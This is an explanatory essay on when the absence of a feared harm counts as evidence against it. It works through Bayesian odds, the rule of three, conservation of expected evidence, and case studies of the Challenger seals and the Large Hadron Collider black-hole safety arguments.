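# "It has not happened yet" and "it is not plausible" in judging speculative technology risks

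## What the absence of an event can and cannot show

A speculative technology risk is a harm that some people expect from a technology but that nobody has yet seen it cause. People have feared such harms from technologies such as particle accelerators, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence. How strongly the absence of a harm counts as evidence against it depends on how likely we were to have seen the harm by now if the danger were real. The two sides in arguments about these risks often leave this out, though each has a point. A sceptic points out that the harm has not happened, perhaps after decades of warnings, and concludes that it is not plausible. A believer answers that no disaster had ever happened before it did.

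### Three claims

People who dismiss a risk may mean that the harm has not happened, that it is unlikely to happen soon, or that it could not happen at all.

The statement "the harm has not occurred" is an observation of non-occurrence, meaning that nobody has seen the harm over a stated period or number of trials. Records settle whether it is true, provided that somebody was keeping them. The statement "the harm is unlikely soon" is a forecast about the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event occurs in the next period given that it has not occurred so far. The statement "the harm could not occur" is a claim about the mechanism, the causal chain by which the technology would produce the harm. "Not plausible" is the right phrase only for this last claim, and someone who makes it should be able to say which link in the chain fails and why.

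"It has not happened yet" and "it is not plausible" are separate claims, and one can be supported without the other. A dam with a cracked foundation may have stood for fifty years and will probably stand next year, yet an engineer can explain how it would fail. We can also dismiss a machine that would run forever without fuel without needing a long record of trials. Problems arise when someone has evidence only that an event has not happened and concludes that its mechanism could not work. That inference is sometimes justified, and probability theory gives a way to tell when.

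### How much non-occurrence is worth

Bayes's theorem is the rule for revising a probability in light of an observation. The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before taking the observation into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its rival, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the rival is true.

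Suppose now that a real danger would have shown itself by today with probability q. If the technology is dangerous, the chance of having seen nothing is 1 − q. If it is harmless, the harm never comes, and the chance of having seen nothing is 1. The likelihood ratio is (1 − q)/1, and therefore:

posterior odds of danger = prior odds of danger × (1 − q)

Someone who starts at 50% has prior odds of 1. If q is 5%, her posterior odds are 0.95, a probability of 0.95/1.95 or about 49%, so she has learned almost nothing. If q is 90%, the same absence of the event lowers her odds to 0.1, a probability of 0.1/1.1 or about 9%. The table gives the posterior for some other starting points.

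| Chance q that a real danger would have shown itself by now | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 48.7% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33.3% | 81.8% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Two people can therefore read the same record and agree about q, yet reach very different probabilities of danger because they started with different reasons for or against the mechanism. The probability of danger reaches zero only if q is exactly 1, meaning that a real danger would have been certain to appear. The same factor applies when a dated forecast (a prediction that an event will occur by a stated date) passes its deadline.

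The value of q depends mostly on exposure, which is the number of occasions, or the length of time, on which the harm could have occurred. If the chance of harm is p on each of n independent trials, then q = 1 − (1 − p)^n. A danger with a hazard rate of 1% a year has only a 9.6% chance of causing harm within ten years, so ten years without harm lower a 50% prior that the danger is real to 47.5%. A hundred years without harm would lower it to about 27%.

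A run of trials without harm also limits how high the rate of harm can plausibly be. If each trial has probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing none in N trials is (1 − p)^N, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Cook (2011) uses a mutation in tumours to show why such a run is unusually good evidence that something is rare. If researchers test N subjects and never find the mutation, the interval for its frequency shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but if they find it in 40% of subjects, the interval shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. With 10,000 subjects, the widths are on the order of 1/10,000 and 1/100.

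The absence of an event is very poor evidence that the event is impossible. After a hundred trials without it, the likelihood ratio between a one-in-a-million chance per trial and no chance at all is 0.9999, so the trials give almost no reason to favor one hypothesis over the other.

A period without harm can justify a lower forecast even for someone who remains certain that harm is possible. Suppose someone is certain that a technology is dangerous but unsure whether its hazard rate is 20% or 1% a year, and considers the two equally likely. Her probability of harm in the coming year is 10.5%. The probability of ten years without incident is 0.107 at the higher rate and 0.904 at the lower one, so after ten such years she gives the higher rate a probability of about 11% and the lower one 89%. Her probability of harm in the next year has fallen to 3%, although she still assigns no probability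 to the harm being impossible.

### The slogan

This is hard to reconcile with the well-known saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the saying's earliest known use to an 1895 quarrel among geologists. Henry Howorth had proposed that certain foreign boulders in England were anchors left by Danish pirates. If a glacier had carried them, he asked, where was its terminal moraine, the bank of sediment that builds up at a glacier's front? Thomas Sheppard replied that a possible moraine had already been found. He added that the ice sheet might have existed even without one, since, as Dugald Bell had remarked, absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

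Bell did not follow his own maxim. In 1897 he argued that the sea had never covered the land in question, because it would have left traces in "innumerable localities" and almost none had been found. He also considered whether later glaciers might have scraped the traces away, and rejected the idea. In the terms used above, he reasoned well, because he argued that q was high before treating the absence as evidence.

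The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) analysed this question using the Law of Likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. His main example is the search for a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. Finding such a fossil is more probable if the species share an ancestor than if they do not. The probabilities of finding and not finding it must add up to one under each hypothesis, so not finding it is less probable if the species share an ancestor, and counts against common ancestry. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a comment on Sober, concludes more generally that an experiment that could support a hypothesis must also be able to count against it.

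Failing to find something can be much weaker evidence than finding it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dig has a 2% chance of finding an intermediate if the species share an ancestor and a 0.1% chance if they do not. A find then multiplies the odds of common ancestry by 20, while a failure multiplies them by 0.98/0.999, or about 0.98. The failure changes the odds so little because it was to be expected either way, whereas a find would be very surprising under separate ancestry. Brewer reports that Sober concluded the slogan is false if taken literally, but that people tend to see no harm in treating a small difference as none. Most arguments about technology risk have a similar asymmetry, and it is reasonable that one accident may establish a danger when years without one would have been only weak evidence against it.

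Strevens offers a more charitable reading of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", on which absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. His example is an expedition looking for fossils of an intermediate form. He first sets aside expeditions that have not come back yet or whose truck broke down on the way, because without a completed search there is no result to weigh. When the dig goes to plan, everyone can agree that the chance of finding no fossil is about 1 if the form never existed. The chance of finding none if it did exist depends on where the creature lived, what ate it, how its remains might have fossilized, and whether they lay where the expedition would dig. Different scientists will estimate that chance differently, and the strength of the evidence varies with the estimate.

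Uncertainty about the chances of fossilisation and discovery matters much less when a fossil is found than when a search fails. No one can find a fossil of a form that never existed, so a find shows that the form existed, however unlikely the discovery was. When the hypothesis is common ancestry, the uncertain chances appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio for a find and largely cancel, but they do not cancel in the ratio for a failed search.

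Strevens offers this as an interpretation of the slogan but does not defend it. He admits it implies that a fruitless search is never scientific evidence that a thing does not exist unless the searchers have looked everywhere. He allows that this may go a little too far, and it surely does. But he correctly identifies the quantity that people dispute. Two observers who agree that nothing has happened may put q at 30% and 60%, and from a prior of 50% they will arrive at 41% and 29%. Strevens holds that agreement on the direction of the change is worthless without agreement on its size. That seems too strong when the parties can agree on a range, and facts about exposure and detection can often narrow that range.

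In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He grants that absence of proof is not proof of absence, since "A implies B" does not entail "not-A implies not-B". But the prior probability of a hypothesis is a weighted average of its probability if the evidence is seen and its probability if it is not. If seeing the evidence would raise the probability, not seeing it must lower it. Absence is therefore always some evidence, and it is stronger when the cause was more likely to produce a sign. Fossils form rarely, so one gap in the record means little when there are many good finds already, but Yudkowsky thinks it would be time to worry if there had never been a single find.

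He and Sober agree on the mathematics, which is not in doubt. Brewer accepts it too, but thinks it leaves out how scientists reason from absences. His example is the start of plate tectonics, which geologists have dated to anywhere from less than a billion to about four billion years ago. Several features of the rock record seem to form only where plates collide or slide under one another. One is blueschist, a rock that needs unusual temperature and pressure to form. Apart from a few disputed older specimens, these features appear only within the last billion years. Older traces are scarce in any case, so by Sober's reckoning their absence should count for almost nothing. Yet the geologist Robert Stern treats it as evidence that modern plate tectonics had not started.

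Stern argues that erosion did not destroy the early record, because it should wear away different kinds of trace at different speeds, yet the frequencies of these traces rise and fall together over time. He also argues that if evidence of plate movement survives from both before and after a certain period, evidence from the period itself should have survived too. Other geologists answer that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster, destroying the blueschist, or that blueschist could not form under the conditions of the time. Brewer concludes that researchers should treat the absence as evidence because doing so gives them a framework for investigating such side assumptions, which they might otherwise never examine. He calls this the Pragmatic View.

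This is sound advice but a less convincing objection to the probabilistic account. With both of his arguments, Stern tries to show that the traces would have survived, which means that q is higher than people think, and Brewer himself describes that effort as consistent with the view he is criticising. A reason to investigate a hypothesis is also not in itself a reason to believe it. A geologist loses little if he provisionally assumes that the plates stood still and is wrong, but a regulator who provisionally assumes that a danger is absent may lose more. Brewer's other observation does apply to such dangers: an absence becomes stronger evidence when people look hard for other explanations of it and find none.

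### Conservation of expected evidence

The argument from the weighted average has a more general form, under the name of conservation of expected evidence. The LessWrong entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives it as a consequence of probability theory, also known as the law of total expectation: a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. With H for the hypothesis and E for the event:

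P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

In the earlier example, the prior probability of danger is 50%, and q, the chance of seeing the harm if the danger is real, is 5%. The overall chance of seeing the harm is therefore 2.5%. Seeing it would raise the probability of danger to 100%, while not seeing it would lower that probability to 48.7%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these two probabilities average to the prior: 0.025 × 100% + 0.975 × 48.7% = 50%.

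*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that a person can predict which way her opinion will probably move, because the principle requires only that her possible future opinions, weighted by their probability, average out to her current one. In the example, she can be 97.5% sure in advance that she will end up slightly less worried. Someone who believes in a real but infrequent danger should therefore expect her concern to decline slowly over quiet years, and that decline is no sign of complacency.

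The same essay also points out that the two outcomes to weigh against each other are making an observation and not making it. For a feared harm, people usually have only the absence of any *report*, so q has to be the chance that the harm would have occurred and that somebody would have noticed and reported it. If a real danger would have struck by now with probability 90%, but observers would recognise and report only one case in five, q is 18%, and a prior of 50% falls to no lower than 45%.

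The principle forbids counting both an event and its absence as evidence for the same thing. The standard example is from 21 February 1942, when Earl Warren, Attorney General of California, testified in San Francisco before a congressional committee on the removal of Japanese Americans from the coast. He noted that many people took the lack of sabotage in the state to mean that nobody had planned any. According to Digital History's *California Attorney General Earl Warren*, he called this lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He believed the fifth column, a hidden body of enemy supporters, was holding back to strike at a chosen moment, as at Pearl Harbor. The Los Angeles Times (2021) recounts that he dismissed as immaterial the fact that neither the FBI nor the military had found evidence even of surveillance.

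Yudkowsky, who takes the case from a 1988 book by Robyn Dawes, argues that the absence of sabotage was evidence against a fifth column, whether weak or strong. A fifth column might well delay its sabotage, but an absence of sabotage was even more likely if there was no fifth column. If the absence of sabotage had been evidence for a fifth column, a blown-up bridge would have had to be evidence against one, which Warren probably would not have accepted.

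Warren's reasoning is partly right, and an example shows where it goes wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance of no saboteurs, a 10% chance of saboteurs who strike when they can, and a 10% chance of a disciplined network that waits for a date. The chance of seeing no sabotage so far would be 20% with the opportunists, and 100% with the network or with no saboteurs. After the quiet weeks, the probability of the network rises slightly, to about 11%. That increase comes entirely from the opportunists, whose probability falls to 2%. The network is still only one-eighth as probable as no saboteurs, and the total probability of saboteurs of any kind falls from 20% to 13%.

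Warren also offered maps as evidence. His statement in *National Defense Migration*, the printed record of the hearings, describes county maps showing Japanese-owned or Japanese-occupied land close to airfields, power lines and aircraft factories. When a congressman asked whether the owners might simply have been shrewd buyers, Warren said they could have been, but that he was inclined to doubt it. His case had to rest on the maps alone, however strong they were as evidence, and the lack of sabotage should have weakened it somewhat.

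The same test applies to anyone who defends a warning about a technology by saying that the danger stays hidden until late. They may be right, but the absence of visible harm is not evidence for a danger, even one that was always going to stay hidden. Anyone who makes this claim only after no harm has appeared should explain how probable it seemed beforehand that the danger would stay hidden.

### Why a harm may be absent

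Estimating q requires asking why the event has not happened. There are at least six possible reasons, and several can hold at once. They have very different implications for the future.

- There is no mechanism. Some link in the causal chain fails, and the harm could not occur however long anyone waited. Only this reason makes the harm implausible in the strict sense, and the best support for it usually comes from studying the chain.
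- The rate is low. The mechanism works, but seldom, and a run of quiet years is what one would expect.
- There has been little exposure. Few people have used the technology, or not for long, or not in the conditions under which it would do harm.
- Prevention has succeeded. People saw the danger and took precautions. The record then describes the technology together with its precautions, and is a bad guide to what would follow if someone dropped them.
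- Detection is poor. The harm has occurred and nobody has recognised it, or those who did have kept it to themselves. At the extreme lies an observation selection effect, where the harm would have left no one to observe it.
- The technology is not yet capable. Until it is, q stays at zero however many years go by, because none of them was a trial of the danger. Once the capability arrives, the hazard rate can rise sharply with nothing in the earlier record to announce it.

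## Twenty-four space shuttle flights without a loss

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times before that and brought every crew home. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figure and managers the lower one. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

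### What the safe flights were worth

The probability of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.9998 if the managers were right and 0.99^24, or 0.79, if the engineers were right. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.3 in the managers' favour, so someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely at the start should have given the managers' figure a probability of 56% by January 1986. Almost five years of flights had provided little evidence about which estimate was right, even though the two differed by a factor of a thousand.

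The 25th flight ended in a loss, which is 1,000 times more probable if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, than if it is 1 in 100,000. The 24 safe flights slightly favour the lower figure, so the full record favours the engineers' estimate by nearly 800 to 1. A risk of 1 in 25 fits that record about twice as well as 1 in 100 does, so the record does not show that the engineers' estimate was correct.

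The managers had not derived their figure from the flights. Feynman quoted a NASA document's claim that the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because the shuttle carried people. He wondered whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. In the same document, NASA declined to calculate a failure rate from past rocket launches, yet cited its history of success as support.

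### The rule of three

Surgeons have a similar problem when a new operation has gone well on its first few dozen patients. Hanley and Lippman-Hand addressed it in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, which is the source of the rule of three. Under this rule, if an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

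In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule of three whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. They give the rule for more than 30 patients, but it is still a fair approximation for 24 flights, since 3/24 is 12.5% and the exact bound is 11.7%. The flights alone could not rule out a one-in-nine chance of losing the crew on each flight. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to bring the bound down to the engineers' 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to bring it down to the managers' 1 in 100,000.

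A bound of 12% is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against using such bounds for the sake of caution, since they can backfire in later calculations, and recommends putting all the available information into the prior. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose the boosters, the engines and the heat shield each came through 24 flights without a failure. Each has a bound of 12.5%, and the three add up to 37.5%, but the same flights give a bound of 12.5% for the shuttle as a whole.

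NASA also had data from other rockets. Its range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two such rockets, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each meant a risk of about 1 in 50 per flight. If, for illustration, we treat that 1 in 50 risk as equivalent to 50 earlier flights with one loss, adding the 24 safe flights gives one loss in 74, or 1.4%.

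NASA had lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights by the time it retired the fleet in 2011, a loss rate of 1.5%. If the risk were a constant 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would be about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would be about one in a million.

The risk changed greatly over time, which the average does not show. A later study by a NASA safety office, described in a news report quoted by collectSPACE, put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with the loss of Challenger. On those figures, the chance of 24 safe flights was only about 7%, so NASA had been lucky. Anyone who reasoned correctly from the flights alone would have moved towards an estimate that was much too low. The study depends on a model made with decades of hindsight, and the flights cannot confirm it. The model implies between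 two and three losses on average in the first 25 flights, though the chance of one or none was still about a quarter.

A safe return did not in itself make the space shuttle's next flight any safer. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA analysis of the whole programme, Hamlin (2011) concluded that the shuttle's risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main sources. The risk fell in steps after the two accidents, when those sources had become apparent, and by the end of the programme it was lower by almost a factor of ten.

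Engineers could learn faster from ground tests than from flights. Feynman reports that the shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Each flight used three engines for roughly 500 seconds, so 24 flights account for only about 36,000 of those seconds. Thirteen of the failures came in the first half of the running time and three in the second, good evidence that the engineers were finding and fixing faults. Feynman still thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, while NASA management put the engines' risk at 1 in 100,000.

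### Eroded seals

There had also been warning signs on the safe flights. The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were each a stack of segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. After earlier flights, engineers had found that the gas had eaten into a ring (erosion) or leaked past it (blow-by), the same mechanism that later destroyed Challenger.

Feynman argued that if the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA would see only perfect flights, whereas a much larger risk should produce troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of trials. The damage to the seals was therefore far better evidence than the count of losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shuttle with a 1% risk had an 80% chance of showing such damage within 24 flights, and one with the managers' risk had a 4% chance. The damage would then favour the engineers' estimate by 20 to 1, or by about 16 to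 1 after allowing for the 24 safe returns.

NASA officials instead claimed "a safety factor of three". On one earlier flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius, and in a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one full radius. Feynman objected that this misused the term. An engineer may design a bridge to bear three times its expected load, to allow for unexpected loads and flaws. If a beam cracks one-third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

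Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, fitted to data on a similar material. Some of the data points lay at twice the fitted curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. Because of blow-by, a ring could also fail without eroding all the way through. Nobody knew why these problems affected some joints and not others, so nobody could say how bad they might be on the next flight.

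### How damage became acceptable

Feynman compared the reliance on past flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the comparison as a description of how people at NASA saw their decisions. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says that nobody was playing roulette, because analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly. She calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat departures from a standard as normal.

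In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes three ways the warnings came to seem less serious. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually the damage became routine, and people took the pattern as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Every shuttle mission had some anomalies, so one more did not stand out.

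The engineers were at least trying to learn from evidence, as Vaughan maintains, but they gave it too much weight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* mentions a heat-resistant putty that they used as an additional sealant, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. But the damage varied from flight to flight anyway. If half of all flights would have shown no erosion without any repair, one clean flight after a repair at most doubles the odds that the repair worked. A worse mistake was that people at NASA, who took flights without damage as evidence that the seals were safe, came to take flights with familiar damage as evidence of safety too. This breaks the same rule of probability that Earl Warren broke when he treated the absence of sabotage as a sign of danger.

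NASA's organisation made the belief hard to correct. Vaughan found that senior officials knew about the O-ring problem but depended on the project groups to analyse it. Each time a group judged the damage acceptable, it passed that conclusion up the hierarchy, and the conclusion became the basis for the next assessment. NASA did stop flights to repair faults that clearly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule left no time for a thorough study of a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Vaughan describes the same pattern in the loss of Columbia 17 years later. Foam had been striking the shuttle for years, and a few days after the accident the programme manager held up a piece of foam and doubted that it was the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

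### Experiments on near misses

Accident histories have a weakness as evidence about judgement, because their writers know the outcome. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) avoids this problem by using experiments. It defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure. In the first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both students and NASA employees and contractors gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, and significantly different ones after a failure. Participants judged the decisions by their outcomes, even when those outcomes had depended on luck.

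The second set of studies tested how near misses affect people's decisions. In one experiment, participants chose the daily operations of a simulated vehicle that could suffer wheel damage. Everyone received the same data about failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph describing earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants took the extra risk because they had lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. That might have been sensible, since learning that others came through the same hazard is some reason to think it less deadly. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate. If that is right, reminding people of the correct figure may do little good, since they can repeat it and still take the extra risk.

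The same near miss can make people complacent or alert them to danger, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hazards such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig, and found that people underestimated later danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon, writing for PreventionWeb, separates "resilient" near misses, after which people think the system is robust, from "vulnerable" ones, after which they notice how exposed it is. If a few well-placed trees save a house from a mudslide, people may see the house as safe or as lucky.

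People also have to report near misses before anyone can learn from them. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes how Peter Madsen and colleagues studied anomalies on two decades of unmanned NASA flights. They found that people were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety. A fall in recorded near misses may therefore mean that the danger has fallen, or only that people are reporting less.

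### When surviving damage is evidence of safety

There was a reasonable argument for accepting the eroded seals. Many machines work safely with some damage, and surviving it repeatedly is evidence of how much they can take. Suppose a joint with an eroded ring has either a 50% or a 5% chance of failing on each flight, and that the two are equally likely at first. After five flights on which an eroded ring has held, the probability of the lower figure rises to 96%, and the overall chance of failure on the next such flight falls from 27.5% to about 7%. Engineers would be wrong to ignore this. But 7% is still a terrible risk, and only the flights with erosion count in the calculation, because flights with undamaged rings provide no evidence about how a damaged ring behaves.

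Feynman took the argument seriously when it was made about cracked turbine blades in the main engines. NASA held that cracks grew into fractures slowly enough for inspectors to find them and replace the blades between flights. "This may in fact be true", Feynman wrote. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds each with a few cracked blades, none of which had broken. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies civil aircraft engines, normally counted a crack as a failure. It was considering whether to allow credit for the time a crack takes to grow, if engineers analysed the growth carefully with known models, stayed within a known range of experience and thoroughly tested the materials. Feynman judged that the shuttle's engines met none of these conditions.

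Nobody understood what caused the erosion of the shuttle's seals, and Challenger's last launch fell outside the range of previous experience. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, managers went ahead despite record low temperatures and ice on the launch pad. Engineers had warned about the cold but did not have enough data to persuade the managers that it was unsafe to fly. The earlier flights could not supply that data because none had launched in such cold.

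## How particle accelerators were shown not to threaten the Earth

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) produced its first collisions, it had no safety record. The LHC is an underground ring near Geneva, run by the physics laboratory CERN, in which protons travel at almost the speed of light and collide head-on. NASA's managers could point to 24 safe shuttle flights, but the LHC had no trials, and the rule of three gives no bound on the risk without them. CERN could not build a record by cautious testing either, because critics feared that a single collision might destroy the Earth. Anyone who wanted to call this harm implausible had to show that some step in the mechanism fails, or find places where the same collisions had already happened.

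### The feared mechanisms

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three disasters that people feared from the LHC and from an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). One was vacuum decay. Empty space might not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough collision might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

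Another fear concerned strange matter. Ordinary matter is made of electrons and two kinds of quark, and strange matter would contain a third, the strange quark. Some physicists have speculated that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter. If so, a small lump of it, called a strangelet, might convert each nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it had converted the whole planet.

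The LHC debate was mostly about black holes. Under general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC could not make one, because gravity between particles is far too weak. But in some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions too small to notice, and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances. The LHC might then make black holes far smaller than an atom. If one were stable and came to rest inside the Earth, it might slowly absorb the planet.

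### Why a microscopic black hole should decay

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes radiate energy, so a microscopic one should evaporate almost at once. Physicists broadly accept this result, but no experiment had confirmed it when CERN was preparing to start the LHC. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) concede that Hawking's original derivation used assumptions that are apparently not valid, but point out that physicists have since reached the same result by several other methods.

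Giddings and Mangano also argue more generally that a black hole made from colliding quarks should decay into ordinary particles, and they expect this to take about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. In quantum mechanics, any decay that no conservation law forbids will occur, and ordinary particles could carry away all of the black hole's conserved quantities, such as its electric charge.

CERN's critics had some reason to be wary of such assurances. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the case for safety changed over time. Physicists gave assurances in 1999 that turned out to be substantially mistaken, a 2003 CERN report relied on Hawking radiation, and the 2008 work combined several arguments. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that writings by the physicist William Unruh had weakened the 2003 argument by 2008. People who keep a conclusion but replace the reasons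 for it may be defending a decision they have already made, or they may be repairing a good case as others find its faults. A fair test is whether the new argument still works if the old one is false. Giddings and Mangano designed theirs to pass this test by assuming that the black holes do not decay and working out what would follow.

### Collisions that have already happened

Cosmic rays are particles that reach us from space, and the fastest carry far more energy than the LHC can give a proton. If LHC collisions were dangerous, cosmic rays should have been causing disasters for billions of years. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a report that CERN commissioned, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays energetic enough to match an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about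 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun.

If 100,000 programmes have been harmless, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 in 100,000 on the risk from one more. For a billion harmless programmes, the limit is about 3 in a billion. Ellis and colleagues estimate the total for the visible universe at 10³¹ programmes. These cannot all be counted as observed successes, because nobody has inspected every star involved, but there is no sign that such collisions have ever had large-scale effects.

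These bounds hold only if cosmic-ray collisions are comparable to LHC collisions, and for black holes they may not be. In the LHC two protons meet head-on, so anything heavy they create tends to move slowly. A cosmic ray strikes a particle at rest, so whatever they create keeps moving fast. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass harmlessly through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might stay.

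Most of these black holes would at first carry an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Matter slows charged objects in a well-understood way, and Giddings and Mangano calculate that the Earth would stop the lighter black holes and the Sun would stop the heavier ones. Billions would have collected inside both by now, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun is strong evidence that charged black holes are not dangerous.

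A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity. To slow down, it would need to travel roughly 3 million kilometres through matter as dense as the Earth, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter. For this kind of black hole, q, the chance that a real danger would have shown itself by now, is close to zero however many cosmic rays have hit the planet. Giddings and Mangano doubted that such an object could exist, because it would have to lose its charge without decaying, and both processes depend on the same quantum principles. They still assumed that it could exist, and looked for a body dense enough to stop it.

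### The evidence from dense stars

A white dwarf is the remnant of a star, with about the mass of the Sun packed into a ball the size of the Earth. Giddings and Mangano calculated that a heavy enough white dwarf would stop even neutral black holes in the cases where the Earth might be at risk. On their most pessimistic assumptions about cosmic rays, it would trap more than 100 black holes in 50 million years. Each would grow much faster than it could inside the Earth, because a white dwarf is much denser.

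How fast the black hole would grow depends on the number of dimensions. Space and time have four known dimensions, and the theories add at least one more. The table gives the results for the simplest versions of these theories. The calculations assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, so that any error would tend to make the LHC look more dangerous than it is.

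| Total dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | What would have happened to dense stars |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Short | White dwarfs would last no more than a few thousand years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarfs would disappear on similarly short timescales |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | Heavy white dwarfs would disappear within about 80 million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | Neutron stars, which are denser still, would disappear within about 10 million years |

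In more complicated versions, the outcome depends on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left to shine. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, white dwarfs would already have been destroyed. The two ranges overlap, so white dwarfs could not have survived at any distance that would put the Earth in danger.

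Astronomers can see that white dwarfs survive. Giddings and Mangano list eight that are about as heavy as the Sun or heavier, with magnetic fields too weak to drain much energy from incoming cosmic rays. One of them, WD1236-495, has 1.1 times the Sun's mass and is at least a billion years old. It has therefore been exposed to an enormous number of cosmic rays, it would have stopped any black holes they produced, and astronomers would have noticed any harm. Under these conditions, the absence of an event comes close to showing that it cannot happen.

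The LHC has since run for years without harm, but that is much weaker evidence of safety. If there were six dimensions, a black hole made in the LHC's first year would take tens of thousands of years to consume the planet, so the Earth would look the same today whether or not one was growing inside it.

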